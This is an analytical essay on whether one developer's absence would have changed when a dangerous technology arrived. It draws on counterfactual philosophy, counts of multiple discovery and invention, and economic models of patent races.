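# Would It Have Been Built Anyway? Judging Whether One Actor's Absence Would Have Changed the Date of a Dangerous Technology

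## What it means to say a technology would have been built anyway

People who build dangerous technology often defend themselves by saying that someone else would have built it anyway. This claim is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different, and people make versions of it about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and artificial intelligence. The telephone is a harmless example. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a US patent application for it. On the same day, a lawyer for another inventor, Elisha Gray, filed a caveat, a formal notice that an inventor was working on something and meant to patent it. Bell got the patent, but if he had fallen ill that winter, the telephone would probably not have been delayed for long.

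That deals with whether the capability would have appeared at all. When it would have appeared is a separate question, and the shared filing date is limited evidence about it. Neither man had sent intelligible speech down a wire by 14 February (Bell managed it on 10 March), so the date shows only how close the paperwork was. A third question is who would have controlled the technology, and with what precautions. Gray had co-founded a firm that made equipment for Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, and a Gray patent might well have given the telephone a different owner. For telephones this is a matter of business history, but who controls a weapon or a pathogen, and how carefully, may matter more than when it appears.

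A technology can be almost certain to arrive some day, and yet one builder's absence could delay it until after a war, or leave it to somebody more careful or more reckless. A common mistake is to show that the technology would have come eventually, which is the easy point, and then to argue as if its date and owner followed from that. The historical rate of independent invention supports the claim that many inventions would have come eventually. It is much weaker evidence that they would have come at about the same time, and almost no evidence that they would have come in much the same way.

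### Absence, and the delay it causes

The leader is the actor that first reached a capability. A follower is an actor that reached it later, or would have reached it if the leader had been absent. An actor's absence delay is how much later the capability would have arrived if that actor had been absent. The delay is negative if the capability would have arrived sooner and infinite if it would never have arrived, so the question of whether a technology would have been built at all is an extreme case of the question of when.

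Whether a technology would have been built in one actor's absence can depend on why the actor was absent. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, considers what would have happened if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen one morning when Virmajoki ate it for breakfast. If nobody had gone to the shops, there would probably have been no bread either. If the children had finished the oatmeal, there would still have been bread, and Virmajoki would have eaten that. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, points out that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914, Austria-Hungary's response would have depended on whether the assassin missed, the shot killed the archduke's wife instead, or nobody tried to kill him.

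A technology developer can also be absent in several ways. If it had never existed, its rivals would lack everything it published, everyone it trained and whatever alarm it caused among their leaders. If it exists but stops today, its papers and its former staff's knowledge remain, and only its future contributions disappear. If it stays out of the field and the people and money it would have used go to its rivals, they do much of the work instead, and the delay could be close to nothing.

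The right version of the counterfactual depends on who is asking. A historian assigning credit or blame may want to consider a world in which the developer never existed. A board considering shutting down a project needs the version that starts today, and should account for the fact that the laboratory's engineers could still work elsewhere. Founders deciding whether to start a company should ask where they, their recruits and their investors would go otherwise.

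Virmajoki does not find the ambiguity very serious, because one can simply stipulate a removal that changes nothing else. On this view, people get confused because they replace the question "what if there had been no oatmeal?" with "what would most likely have been going on if there had been no oatmeal?". Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, rejects such removals, arguing that surgical counterfactuals are no more realistic than surgical air strikes. For example, if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election and been hawkish enough to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, he might well also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. With Castro gone, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

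A clean removal is fine for measuring what an actor contributed. But nobody deciding whether to build something can choose a clean removal. How they withdraw affects everyone who stays, so Lebow's argument is the stronger one for their purposes.

### Correcting the observed gap

The obvious evidence about absence delay is the observed gap, the time between the leader's success and the first follower's. If a rival succeeded two years later, the leader's absence would have delayed the technology by two years only if the leader had no effect on the rival, and leaders usually do have one. The leader's success can speed up the rival by proving that the technology is possible. Publications reveal methods, and a frightened government may fund a competing programme. The leader can also slow the rival by hiring its best people, buying up scarce equipment, or convincing its backers that the race is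 over.

So the gap needs a correction:

absence delay = observed gap + the time by which the leader brought the follower forward

Let L be the date the leader succeeded, F the date the follower succeeded, and F* the date the follower would have succeeded without the leader. The absence delay is F* − L, which equals the observed gap (F − L) plus the correction (F* − F). The correction is negative if the leader held the follower back.

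Suppose the leader succeeds in 2020 and the follower in 2022. If the leader sped the follower up by one year, the follower alone would have finished in 2023, so the absence delay is three years. If the leader held the follower back by three years, the follower alone would have finished in 2019, a year before the leader did, so the absence delay is minus one year. If the leader held the follower back by exactly two years, the follower alone would have finished in 2020, so the absence delay is zero. All three cases fit the same observed two-year gap. They differ only in F*, the date the follower would have finished without the leader, which nobody ever observes.

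The negative case, in which the follower would have finished in 2019 without the leader, is possible only if the leader was already hindering the follower before 2020. If a leader affects others only after it succeeds, the follower's history up to that success is the same with or without the leader, and the follower had not finished by then. Anyone who argues that a leader's presence delayed a technology therefore has to find interference in the years before the breakthrough, for example in hiring or funding.

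The observed gap is fixed, so the kind of absence affects only the correction term. In the earlier example, the leader sped its follower up by a year. Suppose half of that help came from papers the leader published before 2018 and the other half came later. If the leader had never existed, the follower would have finished in 2023, a delay of three years. If the leader had stopped at the start of 2018, the follower would have lost only the later six months of help, and the delay would have been two and a half years. If the leader had never formed and its would-be staff had joined the follower, saving it eighteen months, the delay would have been a year and a half. These figures are invented, but changing the meaning of "absent" quite commonly halves the answer.

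The formula also uses one follower to represent all of them. If there are several, the absence delay depends on which would have finished first without the leader, and this need not be the one that actually came second. If the example had another follower, which the leader delayed by two years and which succeeded in 2024, it would have finished in 2022 without the leader. That is ahead of the follower that would have taken until 2023, so the absence delay drops from three years to two. Followers also affect each other, which a single correction term leaves out. Sometimes there is no observed gap to correct, because every follower gave up once the leader had succeeded. Then one has to estimate F* directly from how far they had got.

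### Causes with a backup

Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a counterfactual true. On an older approach, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when A, together with a suitable set of other true statements, implies C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, much of the debate was over what belongs in that set. Most empiricists agreed that the laws of nature do, but it was unclear what else does. This is the same problem of what to hold fixed as in the oatmeal case.

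In the 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, David Lewis analyzes such claims using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. To judge whether there would have been a telephone without Bell, we consider worlds that differ from ours as little as possible except that Bell does not invent one. Those worlds still contain Gray and the telegraph network. A world in which nobody ever discovered electromagnetism also lacks Bell's telephone, but it is too different from ours to count. Judging similarity takes discretion, and people who disagree about a technology often disagree about which worlds are most similar to ours.

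Even if the builder is right that a rival was on the way, the builder can still have caused the technology to exist. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, calls Suzy's throw a pre-empting cause and Billy's the backup. The simple test for causation, "without this, no effect", wrongly implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break, which is why Lewis spent so long repairing the test.

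Lewis observes that in the most familiar cases, the effect itself stops the backup from finishing. A laboratory that drops its project on hearing of a rival's success is like Billy's rock, and the historical record will show one inventor where there might have been two. So the lack of a second invention is weaker evidence against a backup than it looks. Lewis sets aside cases where nothing breaks the tie between two candidates, because we don't know whether to call both of them causes or neither. Bell and Gray come fairly close to such a tie, though patent law still required a winner.

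The leader may only have made the thing happen earlier. *Event-causation* (Bennett, 1987) defends the seemingly commonsense view that hastening an event counts as causing it but delaying it does not. In Bennett's example, heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and the June lightning sets the forest alight. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May. Bennett thinks it absurd to say that the April rain caused the fire. Yet a simple counterfactual theory implies that it did, if one accepts Lawrence Lombard's thesis that an event's time is essential to it. A fire in May would then have been a different fire, so without the rain the June fire would not have occurred. Bennett uses this result against the counterfactual theory.

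In 1998, L. A. Paul proposed a revised definition of causal dependence, which Lewis quotes. It says that one event depends causally on another if, without the other, it would have occurred later or not at all. This counts events that hasten another event among its causes but excludes events that only delay it, as Bennett wanted. Lewis thinks delayers should count too, and would change "later" to "at a different time". He reports that Paul agrees and that Bennett had already stopped treating the two differently in a 1988 book. Lewis also thinks the definition should cover cases where the event would have happened in a different manner.

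The dispute makes less difference for technology than one might expect. If the absence delay is positive, the leader hastened the technology, and Bennett, Paul and Lewis would all call it a cause. The awkward case is a leader that built the technology in 2020 when it would have arrived in 2019 without that leader, which makes the leader both a delayer and the builder. Bennett gives an example of this kind. A patient is ten minutes away from dying of a blood clot when a massage shifts it, but the same massage sets off a different problem, and the patient dies of that two hours later. Bennett counts the massage as both a delayer and a cause. On all of these views, a builder can still be a cause even if someone else would have built the technology. Whether that excuses the builder is a separate moral question.

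In Lewis's final version, an effect can depend on its cause for whether, when and how it happens. This also fits the questions about the telephone well, because whose hands and what precautions are part of the "how". But practically everything then makes some difference. Even a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock. Lewis replies that degree matters, since Suzy's throw changed the shattering far more than the planet did, and I don't see how anyone arguing about technology could do without that reply. Saying "we made a difference" conveys almost nothing, but it is worth finding out whether the difference was three weeks or three years.

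### Testing a historical counterfactual

Since nobody can rerun history, scholars have tried to agree on rules for arguing about it. The best-known set comes from Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who edited *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A sound counterfactual, on their account, meets six tests:

1. Clarity: it states exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow.
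2. Logical consistency: the principles that connect the change to the outcome are compatible with each other and with the change itself.
3. Historical consistency: it rewrites as few well-established facts as possible.
4. Theoretical consistency: the connecting principles fit established theory.
5. Statistical consistency: they fit established statistical regularities.
6. Projectability: they have implications that one can check against other real cases.

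In a 2012 book, Frank Harvey considered whether the United States would still have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had been president instead of George W. Bush. This question has the same form as the builder's claim, and Levy admires the way Harvey handled it. The imagined change, a few hanging chads on Florida ballots, is clear and small. It brings other changes with it, such as different advisers, but none that would undo a Gore victory. Harvey examined the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, public opinion, the failures of US intelligence and Gore's probable dealings with Saddam Hussein, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. The argument is weakest on the statistical test, because there is no large sample of similar presidents, but Levy would accept other kinds of empirical evidence instead. Plenty of people dispute Harvey's conclusion, but they can now do so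 using documents, including many that few had thought relevant before.

The usual example of a bad counterfactual is Robert Fogel's 1964 argument that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railroads. Part of his reasoning was that other technologies would have replaced them, including an earlier internal combustion engine and the automobile. Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars would also have been able to build railroads, so it is logically inconsistent to suppose the country had cars but could not build railroads. Virmajoki thinks this objection is too strict, because one can stipulate that there were no railroads and keep everything else the same. Levy allows that laws or political pressure might have blocked railroads alone. Elster's objection also doesn't apply to the argument about canals, since they needed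 no new engine.

It is easy to make the same mistake in claims about absent developers. The imagined reason for the leader's absence has to be one that would not also stop or delay the follower. If the leader is absent because its government banned the research, the ban also stops a follower in the same country. If the leader fails because a key discovery came five years late, the follower has to wait for that discovery too.

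Minimal rewriting also limits which questions are worth asking. Lebow separates plausible counterfactuals from "miracle" ones, and counts a world without nuclear weapons as a miracle because removing them would mean rewriting a century of science and politics. But plausible changes might have altered when they were built. Miracle counterfactuals can help test theories, but an estimate of absence delay should stick to smaller changes.

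Long chains of reasoning are also risky, because every step has to hold. If each step has an even chance, five in a row have a probability of about 3 per cent, and eight less than half a per cent. The claim that one named rival would have got its funding, kept its staff, solved the technical problem and finished in a particular year depends on such a chain. The claim that somebody would have built the technology within ten years is safer, because it could come true in many ways, but it is much less informative. A builder may have good evidence for this looser claim and hardly any for the precise one.

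Levy also asks whether later developments would have brought history back to its old course after a change, and calls such developments redirecting counterfactuals. McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, said that attacks like the one on the American base at Pleiku in 1965, which many people saw as the trigger for escalation in Vietnam, were like streetcars, and another would be along shortly. People can also bring history back deliberately. Lebow has argued that without the assassination of 1914, growing Russian power would have forced Germany into a more defensive strategy by 1917 and made war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders could foresee this too, and would have had every reason to fight before it happened. Judging what a rival would have done therefore requires asking what the rival knew and wanted, and how it would have reacted to the leader's absence.

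Hindsight makes this harder to judge, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it had to turn out that way. This can lead them to say that a technology was bound to be built. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. One group answered without any prompting, another first saw three junctures at which events might have gone differently, and a third also got arguments for why each alternative was plausible. The more detail the experts had, the more open the outcome seemed to them. The more open view may still be wrong, since vivid scenarios also make people overestimate the likelihood of what they describe, and Lebow acknowledges that the method sets one bias against another. Records from the time are a better check, because hindsight cannot have influenced a follower's budgets, staffing and plans from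 before the leader's success.

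## How often important inventions had a second inventor

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed some 150 multiple discoveries, cases in which two or more people or teams independently reached the same result. The best-known examples are calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the theory of natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, put the sociologist Robert Merton's 1961 collection at 264 cases. Dean Simonton later collected 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand.

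A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are without a count of all discoveries. The 1,434 multiples would be about 72% of 2,000 discoveries, but only about 0.07% of two million. The economist Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that the lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not that they usually do.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also pointed out that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody knows how many competent people have to work on a problem before a solution within a given time becomes likely. Merton thought multiple discoveries showed a kind of inevitability, but only under conditions that scholars had barely identified. If funders cut the number of researchers to one or two, the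 discovery might not come for a long time.

### Rates in papers and patents

Measuring how often discoveries are duplicated requires a defined set of discoveries and a way to spot the duplicates. Clancy collects the studies that come closest to this. In spring 1966, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and asked whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Sixty-three per cent said yes, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. The second figure is more useful because it gives a rate per project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about twice as high, roughly 2.5 per cent. This is compatible with the career figure, since a scientist who runs a 2.5 per cent risk on each of forty projects has about a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once.

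Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein got a similar number from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, where it typically stays confidential until they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when teams had worked out the same structure without knowing about each other. For 2.9 per cent of proteins, more than one team independently worked out the structure between 1999 and 2017.

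Painter and colleagues searched articles on evolutionary medicine for new technical words that later authors kept using. In 197 of 3,488 cases (5.6 per cent), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Some of those papers may have had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is plausible here too.

Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two parties applied for the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds gathered all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides that number by the roughly 6.3 million patents from the corresponding years and gets 0.02 per cent, even assuming that every decision involved a real double invention.

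### A count of major inventions

These studies mostly cover ordinary papers and patents, but people who say that someone else would have built a technology anyway are seldom talking about an ordinary patent. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), by Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, examines major inventions instead. Potter researched the history of the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Potter found some kind of parallel effort in 105 cases (55 per cent). In 72 cases (38 per cent), more than one effort succeeded or came close.

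The larger figure rests on a loose standard. Potter counted written descriptions of mechanisms that could plausibly have worked. Serious attempts that failed also counted, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's effort to make ammonia using high pressure and a metal catalyst, a process that Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later made work. The 72 cases are more impressive. They include the light bulbs of Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, and stainless steel, which seven men in four countries discovered independently. The rate of parallel effort changed little between 1800 and 1970 and was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

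Potter found no parallel effort for about 85 of the 190 inventions, even by the loose standard. That count doesn't support the stronger claim the legal scholar Mark Lemley makes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, that almost all significant technologies had two or more inventors at nearly the same time.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Potter's 38 per cent is more than a thousand times the interference rate. Part of the difference is real, because important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only what scientists could have known before starting work. The more promising proteins attracted more teams, and the most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. This is better evidence that important problems attract more people than the fame of multiple discoveries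 is, because a race can itself make a result famous.

Clancy concludes that ideas are most likely to go undiscovered when their importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter is less worried, because the Wikipedia list includes some inventions of that kind, such as electrical induction, and the rate of parallel effort is still high. But Potter did not analyse those inventions separately and accepts that this is weak evidence. Historians have also researched famous inventions far more thoroughly than obscure ones, so they are more likely to find a forgotten second inventor of the light bulb than of a hinge.

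The studies also use different tests for whether two results are the same. Hill and Stein treat two proteins as the same if they are more than 50 per cent similar. Patent examiners compare claims, and their numbers vary widely with the procedure. Cotropia and Schwartz followed 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, and found that examiners cited about 14 per cent of them when rejecting later applications as not new. Many of those rejections concerned only part of an application, so Clancy reduces the figure to at most 8 per cent over a decade and puts little weight on that estimate. The 8 per cent figure is about four hundred times the interference rate, though it covers a much longer period.

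A loose standard for parallel invention can count people who had an idea but never made it work, as the transistor shows. In 1926, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for an amplifying device that resembled a later type of transistor closely enough to block other people's applications. The Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Transistor?* reports no evidence that Lilienfeld ever built a working amplifier, and Potter thinks the materials of the time would almost certainly have made it impossible. Potter counts the patent as a parallel effort because it shows that someone else had the idea, but it is not evidence that anyone could have made a transistor in the 1920s.

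Independence is hard to prove as well. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after studying a sample of Goodyear's rubber, so Potter tried to leave out cases like this. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, but nobody seems to know whether it gave him the idea for his own. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys how researchers in different fields, from neuroscience to traffic flow, arrived at similar mathematics for systems near a tipping point. It counts six to twelve convergent discoveries, depending on how strictly one defines independence.

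*ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a system that generated 103 research hypotheses from the literature up to 1 January 2026. Later papers contained 40 of them, with shares ranging from 17 to 67 per cent by topic. This suggests that the existing literature is enough to lead others to many of the same ideas. However, some of the matching papers were already public before the cut-off, and the language model behind the system may have seen them in training, so the cut-off does not guarantee that the system reached those ideas independently. Proposing a hypothesis also takes much less work than establishing it.

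Finally, people stop looking once they learn that someone else has succeeded. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patents, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent. Evidently, some inventors had been duplicating work they did not know about. Rivals who give up make the recorded rates too low, while copying and loose definitions make them too high, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

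### Twenty years without a second discoverer

The builder's claim depends on whether someone else would have made the discovery later, even if nobody else made it at the same time. Clancy roughly estimates this chance from the rates of simultaneous discovery. Suppose a project takes a year, and someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing the result in that time. If the researcher drops the project and everyone else carries on as before, the chance that someone publishes it is still 2 to 3 per cent each year. This is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that somebody achieves what nobody has yet achieved.

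If the hazard rate is h per year, the chance that nobody has succeeded after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. After twenty years, this chance is 67 per cent at a hazard rate of 2 per cent, and 54 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent. So if a typical paper's author had given up, probably nobody else would have produced it within twenty years. Clancy suggests that the yearly rate for an important idea might be 10 per cent, which would leave only a 12 per cent chance that nobody had discovered it after twenty years. The table extends the calculation to other periods.

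| Yearly chance | Nobody after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Even odds of discovery by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% | year 34 |
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 54% | 22% | year 23 |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 12% | under 1% | year 7 |

The results depend on how long the original project took. If it took two years, a 2 to 3 per cent risk over the whole project is about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, and the chance that nobody finds the idea in twenty years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. Clancy uses the 10 per cent figure for important ideas as an illustration, and no study has measured it.

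Clancy also doubts that the yearly chance of discovery stays constant. It often rises as instruments improve and other people solve related problems. The chance of inventing a working transistor must have been close to zero in 1926 and much higher twenty years later. If the chance starts at 2 per cent and rises by one percentage point a year, the probability of twenty years without a discovery is about 8 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the chance stays at 2 per cent. The chance can also fall if a field goes out of fashion or loses its funding. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves every five years, the probability that nobody succeeds in twenty years is 38 per cent, about three times as high as with a constant 10 per cent chance.

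Averaging across different ideas can also mislead, even if each idea's chance of rediscovery never changes. Suppose a quarter of ideas have a 10 per cent yearly chance of rediscovery and the rest have none. The average is 2.5 per cent, and applying that to every idea implies that 60 per cent would remain unfound after twenty years. The true figure would be 78 per cent, because most of the ideas that can be rediscovered would have been found by then and the rest never would be. The 60 per cent estimate is also wrong for every individual idea, since each has either a 12 per cent or a 100 per cent chance of remaining unfound.

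### Scientists cut off from each other

Wars and closed borders have sometimes kept scientists from learning what others had found, which makes it much less likely that they gave up because someone else got there first. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85 per cent. They compared the titles of scientific papers, all in English translation where needed. Before 1914, an American title's closest matches from Germany and its allies were about as similar to it as its closest matches from the United States. Similarity to enemy papers declined throughout the war and did not fully recover afterwards.

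If scientific progress followed a fixed path, the two sides' research should have stayed more similar. But titles show what people were working on, not what they discovered, and the war also changed what each side needed from its scientists. The comparison is better evidence that research changes direction than that any particular discovery would not have been made.

Soviet mathematics was separate for much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov, who did important work on probability from the 1930s, built up a school in Moscow. It attracted Vladimir Arnold, who solved one of the famous problems David Hilbert had posed in 1900 and founded the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than one would expect from their numbers. When Soviet mathematicians could travel and communicate more freely, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked one of them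 about a problem that had gone unsolved for twenty years, having already asked everyone in America who seemed likely to know. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

This shows that a large and able community can miss things for decades, but not that it misses the most important things. The number of mathematics papers and the citations to them changed little after the Soviet work became available, which Clancy finds hard to reconcile with there having been many missed discoveries. Perhaps the best Soviet ideas were already known abroad, or Americans had found them independently. Clancy suggests testing this by checking how many of the hundred most cited Soviet papers that had not become known abroad had an American equivalent.

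### Breakthroughs in citation data

Li and colleagues argue that citation data vindicate Merton, and that breakthroughs come in multiples. They use a measure called the D-index, which sorts later papers into those that cite only the paper in question (i), those that cite both it and its references (j), and those that cite only its references (k):

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A paper scores high when later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. Li and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the paper has displaced its most cited reference as the answer to a similar question. They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated papers that displaced the same reference as multiple discoveries. For example, papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel. The distribution of group sizes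 had a long tail of a few very large groups, which contradicts the simpler random pattern Merton had assumed. Merton's own list, Simonton's list and the protein data had distributions of the same shape.

These groups are doubtful examples of multiple discovery. Two papers can replace the same predecessor with different answers, and the later one may have drawn on the earlier. One of the paper's own examples groups James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 work on the double helix with that of Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data, so their work was hardly independent. The distribution of group sizes is also not the same as the share of breakthroughs that had a second discoverer, which is the figure that bears on the builder's claim.

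The index is also unreliable for twin discoveries. The University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption* explains that if two teams make the same discovery and one cites the other, the index can rank one paper at the top and the other at the bottom, or both at the bottom. To deal with this, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2026) developed an alternative measure in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. Their measure places papers in a mathematical space according to the chains of citations around them, so papers with very similar later influence end up close together.

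Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the method to 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Of 483,809 candidate pairs, 162 passed the filters, four of those were on the same topic, and one of the four was confirmed. Simultaneous discoveries appeared about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. Huang attributes this to AI researchers posting their papers online before publication, so that a rival sees the result early and cites it, and parallel discoveries become successive ones. The study also counted only citations between ICLR papers, so it would miss a simultaneous discovery published elsewhere.

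Low counts like these can therefore occur even when many people are working in parallel. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) takes the opposite view of the field's history, arguing that the architectures that came to dominate machine learning in the 2010s emerged from several laboratories at nearly the same time. Li and colleagues write of inevitability, but they accept that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

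### Using a base rate for one dangerous technology

Potter's count is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only that a dangerous technology was a major invention. It gives roughly a two in five chance that somebody else succeeded or came close. The chance that somebody else would eventually have invented it is higher, since some rivals gave up when they heard it had been done and others had not yet begun.

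A weapon's importance is often obvious in advance, which should attract more searchers and further raise the odds of a second inventor. But high cost can limit the number of searchers. Anyone with a workshop and some training could try to build a telephone, while only a few governments could have paid for an atomic bomb in the 1940s. Merton's warning about small numbers of searchers applies strongly to such expensive projects, and Potter's categories do not separate inventions that only a few organisations could afford.

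The counts are much weaker evidence about dates, because Potter recorded whether there was a second effort but not how many years separated it from the first. In England and Scotland, inventors made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year in which the American Cyrus McCormick first operated one. Even with so many people working on the idea, farmers waited decades for a good machine. In Merton's account of genius, other people would eventually make a great scientist's discoveries, but it would take a considerable number of them to replace that scientist. This suggests that if a project depends on an exceptional team, the team's absence could delay its discoveries by years, even though others would eventually make them.

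Even at Clancy's optimistic rate of 10 per cent a year, the chance that somebody makes the discovery is only 10 per cent within one year and 41 per cent within five, though it reaches 88 per cent within twenty. A builder who says that a rival would have finished within a year is claiming a much higher annual chance than any of these studies supports, and needs evidence about that particular rival.

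## What happens to the date when one competitor is removed

A builder who says that a rival would have finished anyway is comparing two races, one with the builder in it and one without. Economists have modelled such races since the late 1970s, mostly to understand firms competing for a patent. Their models show how the expected finishing date changes when one competitor drops out, and the change depends largely on whether the others carry on as before.

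### Rivals whose effort stays the same

In the simplest model, each team has a constant hazard rate, and the teams' chances of success are independent. A team with hazard rate h has a chance of e^(−ht) of not having succeeded by time t. The chance that no team has succeeded is the product of these chances, e^(−Λt), where Λ is the sum of the hazard rates. The average wait for the first success is the area under this curve, 1/Λ. If the combined rate is 0.5 a year, the average wait is two years.

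Suppose the leader accounts for a share s of the combined rate. (Before the race is over, "leader" can only mean the team whose absence is in question, since any of them may win.) Without the leader, the combined rate is (1 − s)Λ and the average wait is 1/((1 − s)Λ). The expected absence delay is the difference between the two waits:

1/((1 − s)Λ) − 1/Λ = s/((1 − s)Λ)

If Λ is 0.5 a year and the leader's share is a quarter, removing the leader raises the average wait from 2 years to 2.67 years, an expected absence delay of eight months.

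That figure is right while nobody knows who will win. On the day the leader succeeds, the other teams still face an expected wait of 1/((1 − s)Λ), or 2.67 years, because under a constant hazard rate they are no closer to success than when they began.

The eight months and the 2.67 years are consistent. In this model, a team's chance of winning equals its share of the combined rate, as Vickers (1985) notes in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, so the leader wins a quarter of the time. In those cases, its absence would have delayed the technology by 2.67 years on average. In the other three quarters, another team finishes first, and the leader's absence would not have changed the date. The average delay across all cases is therefore a quarter of 2.67 years, or about eight months.

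A board deciding whether to enter the race should use the eight months, and a historian who knows that the leader won should use the 2.67 years. A builder who has already succeeded and still says that one entrant matters little is using the eight months when the 2.67 years applies. The table shows both figures for other shares, with the combined rate still at 0.5 a year.

| Leader's share of the combined rate | Expected absence delay before anyone has won | Expected absence delay once the leader has won |
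|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 years | 2.22 years |
| 25% | 0.67 years | 2.67 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 4 years |
| 75% | 6 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 18 years | 20 years |

As the removed competitor's share of the combined rate increases, the delay grows slowly at first and then very fast. A developer's claim to investors that it is far ahead of everyone is therefore hard to reconcile with a claim to critics that its absence would change nothing. The delay also depends on the combined rate itself. If that rate were 2 a year instead of 0.5, losing a team with a quarter share would delay the technology by only two months.

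These figures are averages, and individual cases vary a lot. With an expected wait of 2.67 years, there is a 17 per cent chance that a follower succeeds within six months of the leader and a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years for any to succeed. So even if the leader had no influence on its followers, and the observed gap needed no correction, one short gap would be weak evidence that the followers were usually close behind.

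The model also assumes that the teams' luck is independent, which is often wrong. Teams that use the same method or are waiting for the same material tend to succeed or fail together. Vickers gives the expected time to success for n equal teams, each working at rate x, as 1/(n^(1/ρ) x), where ρ is 1 for independent teams and grows as their luck becomes more closely linked. If four equal teams have an expected time to success of two years, losing one adds 0.67 years if they are independent and 0.31 years if ρ is 2. With perfect correlation there is no delay, because the fourth team was only duplicating the work of the other three.

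Under steady accumulation, the opposite extreme from pure luck, the project is a known amount of work, and each team finishes when it has done all of it. The absence delay is then the follower's lag. If the follower is fourteen months behind, removing the leader delays the technology by fourteen months, no matter how many other teams are further back.

The steady-accumulation model requires evidence of how much of the work the follower had done. The constant-hazard model requires evidence of the follower's present chance of success, which past work does not affect. Vickers remarks that constant-hazard models are not properly models of races, since in a race past effort counts. Large projects usually involve both accumulation and luck. Building a factory is mostly accumulation, while finding out whether an untried design works is closer to luck.

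### Rivals that change their effort

When one competitor leaves, the others may also change how hard they work. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that pay for their research up front. The more a firm spends, the higher its hazard rate, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. With one firm fewer, each of the others invests more, because extra research now raises its chance of winning by a larger amount. But the extra effort does not make up for the missing firm, so the innovation still arrives later on average.

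Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply with the same main title, changed the timing of the payments so that firms pay for research as it proceeds and stop when any firm succeeds. This reverses the response, and each remaining firm invests less when a rival leaves. A firm that succeeds today wins the prize but gives up its chance of winning it later. That chance is worth more when fewer rivals could win first, so the firm gains less by hurrying.

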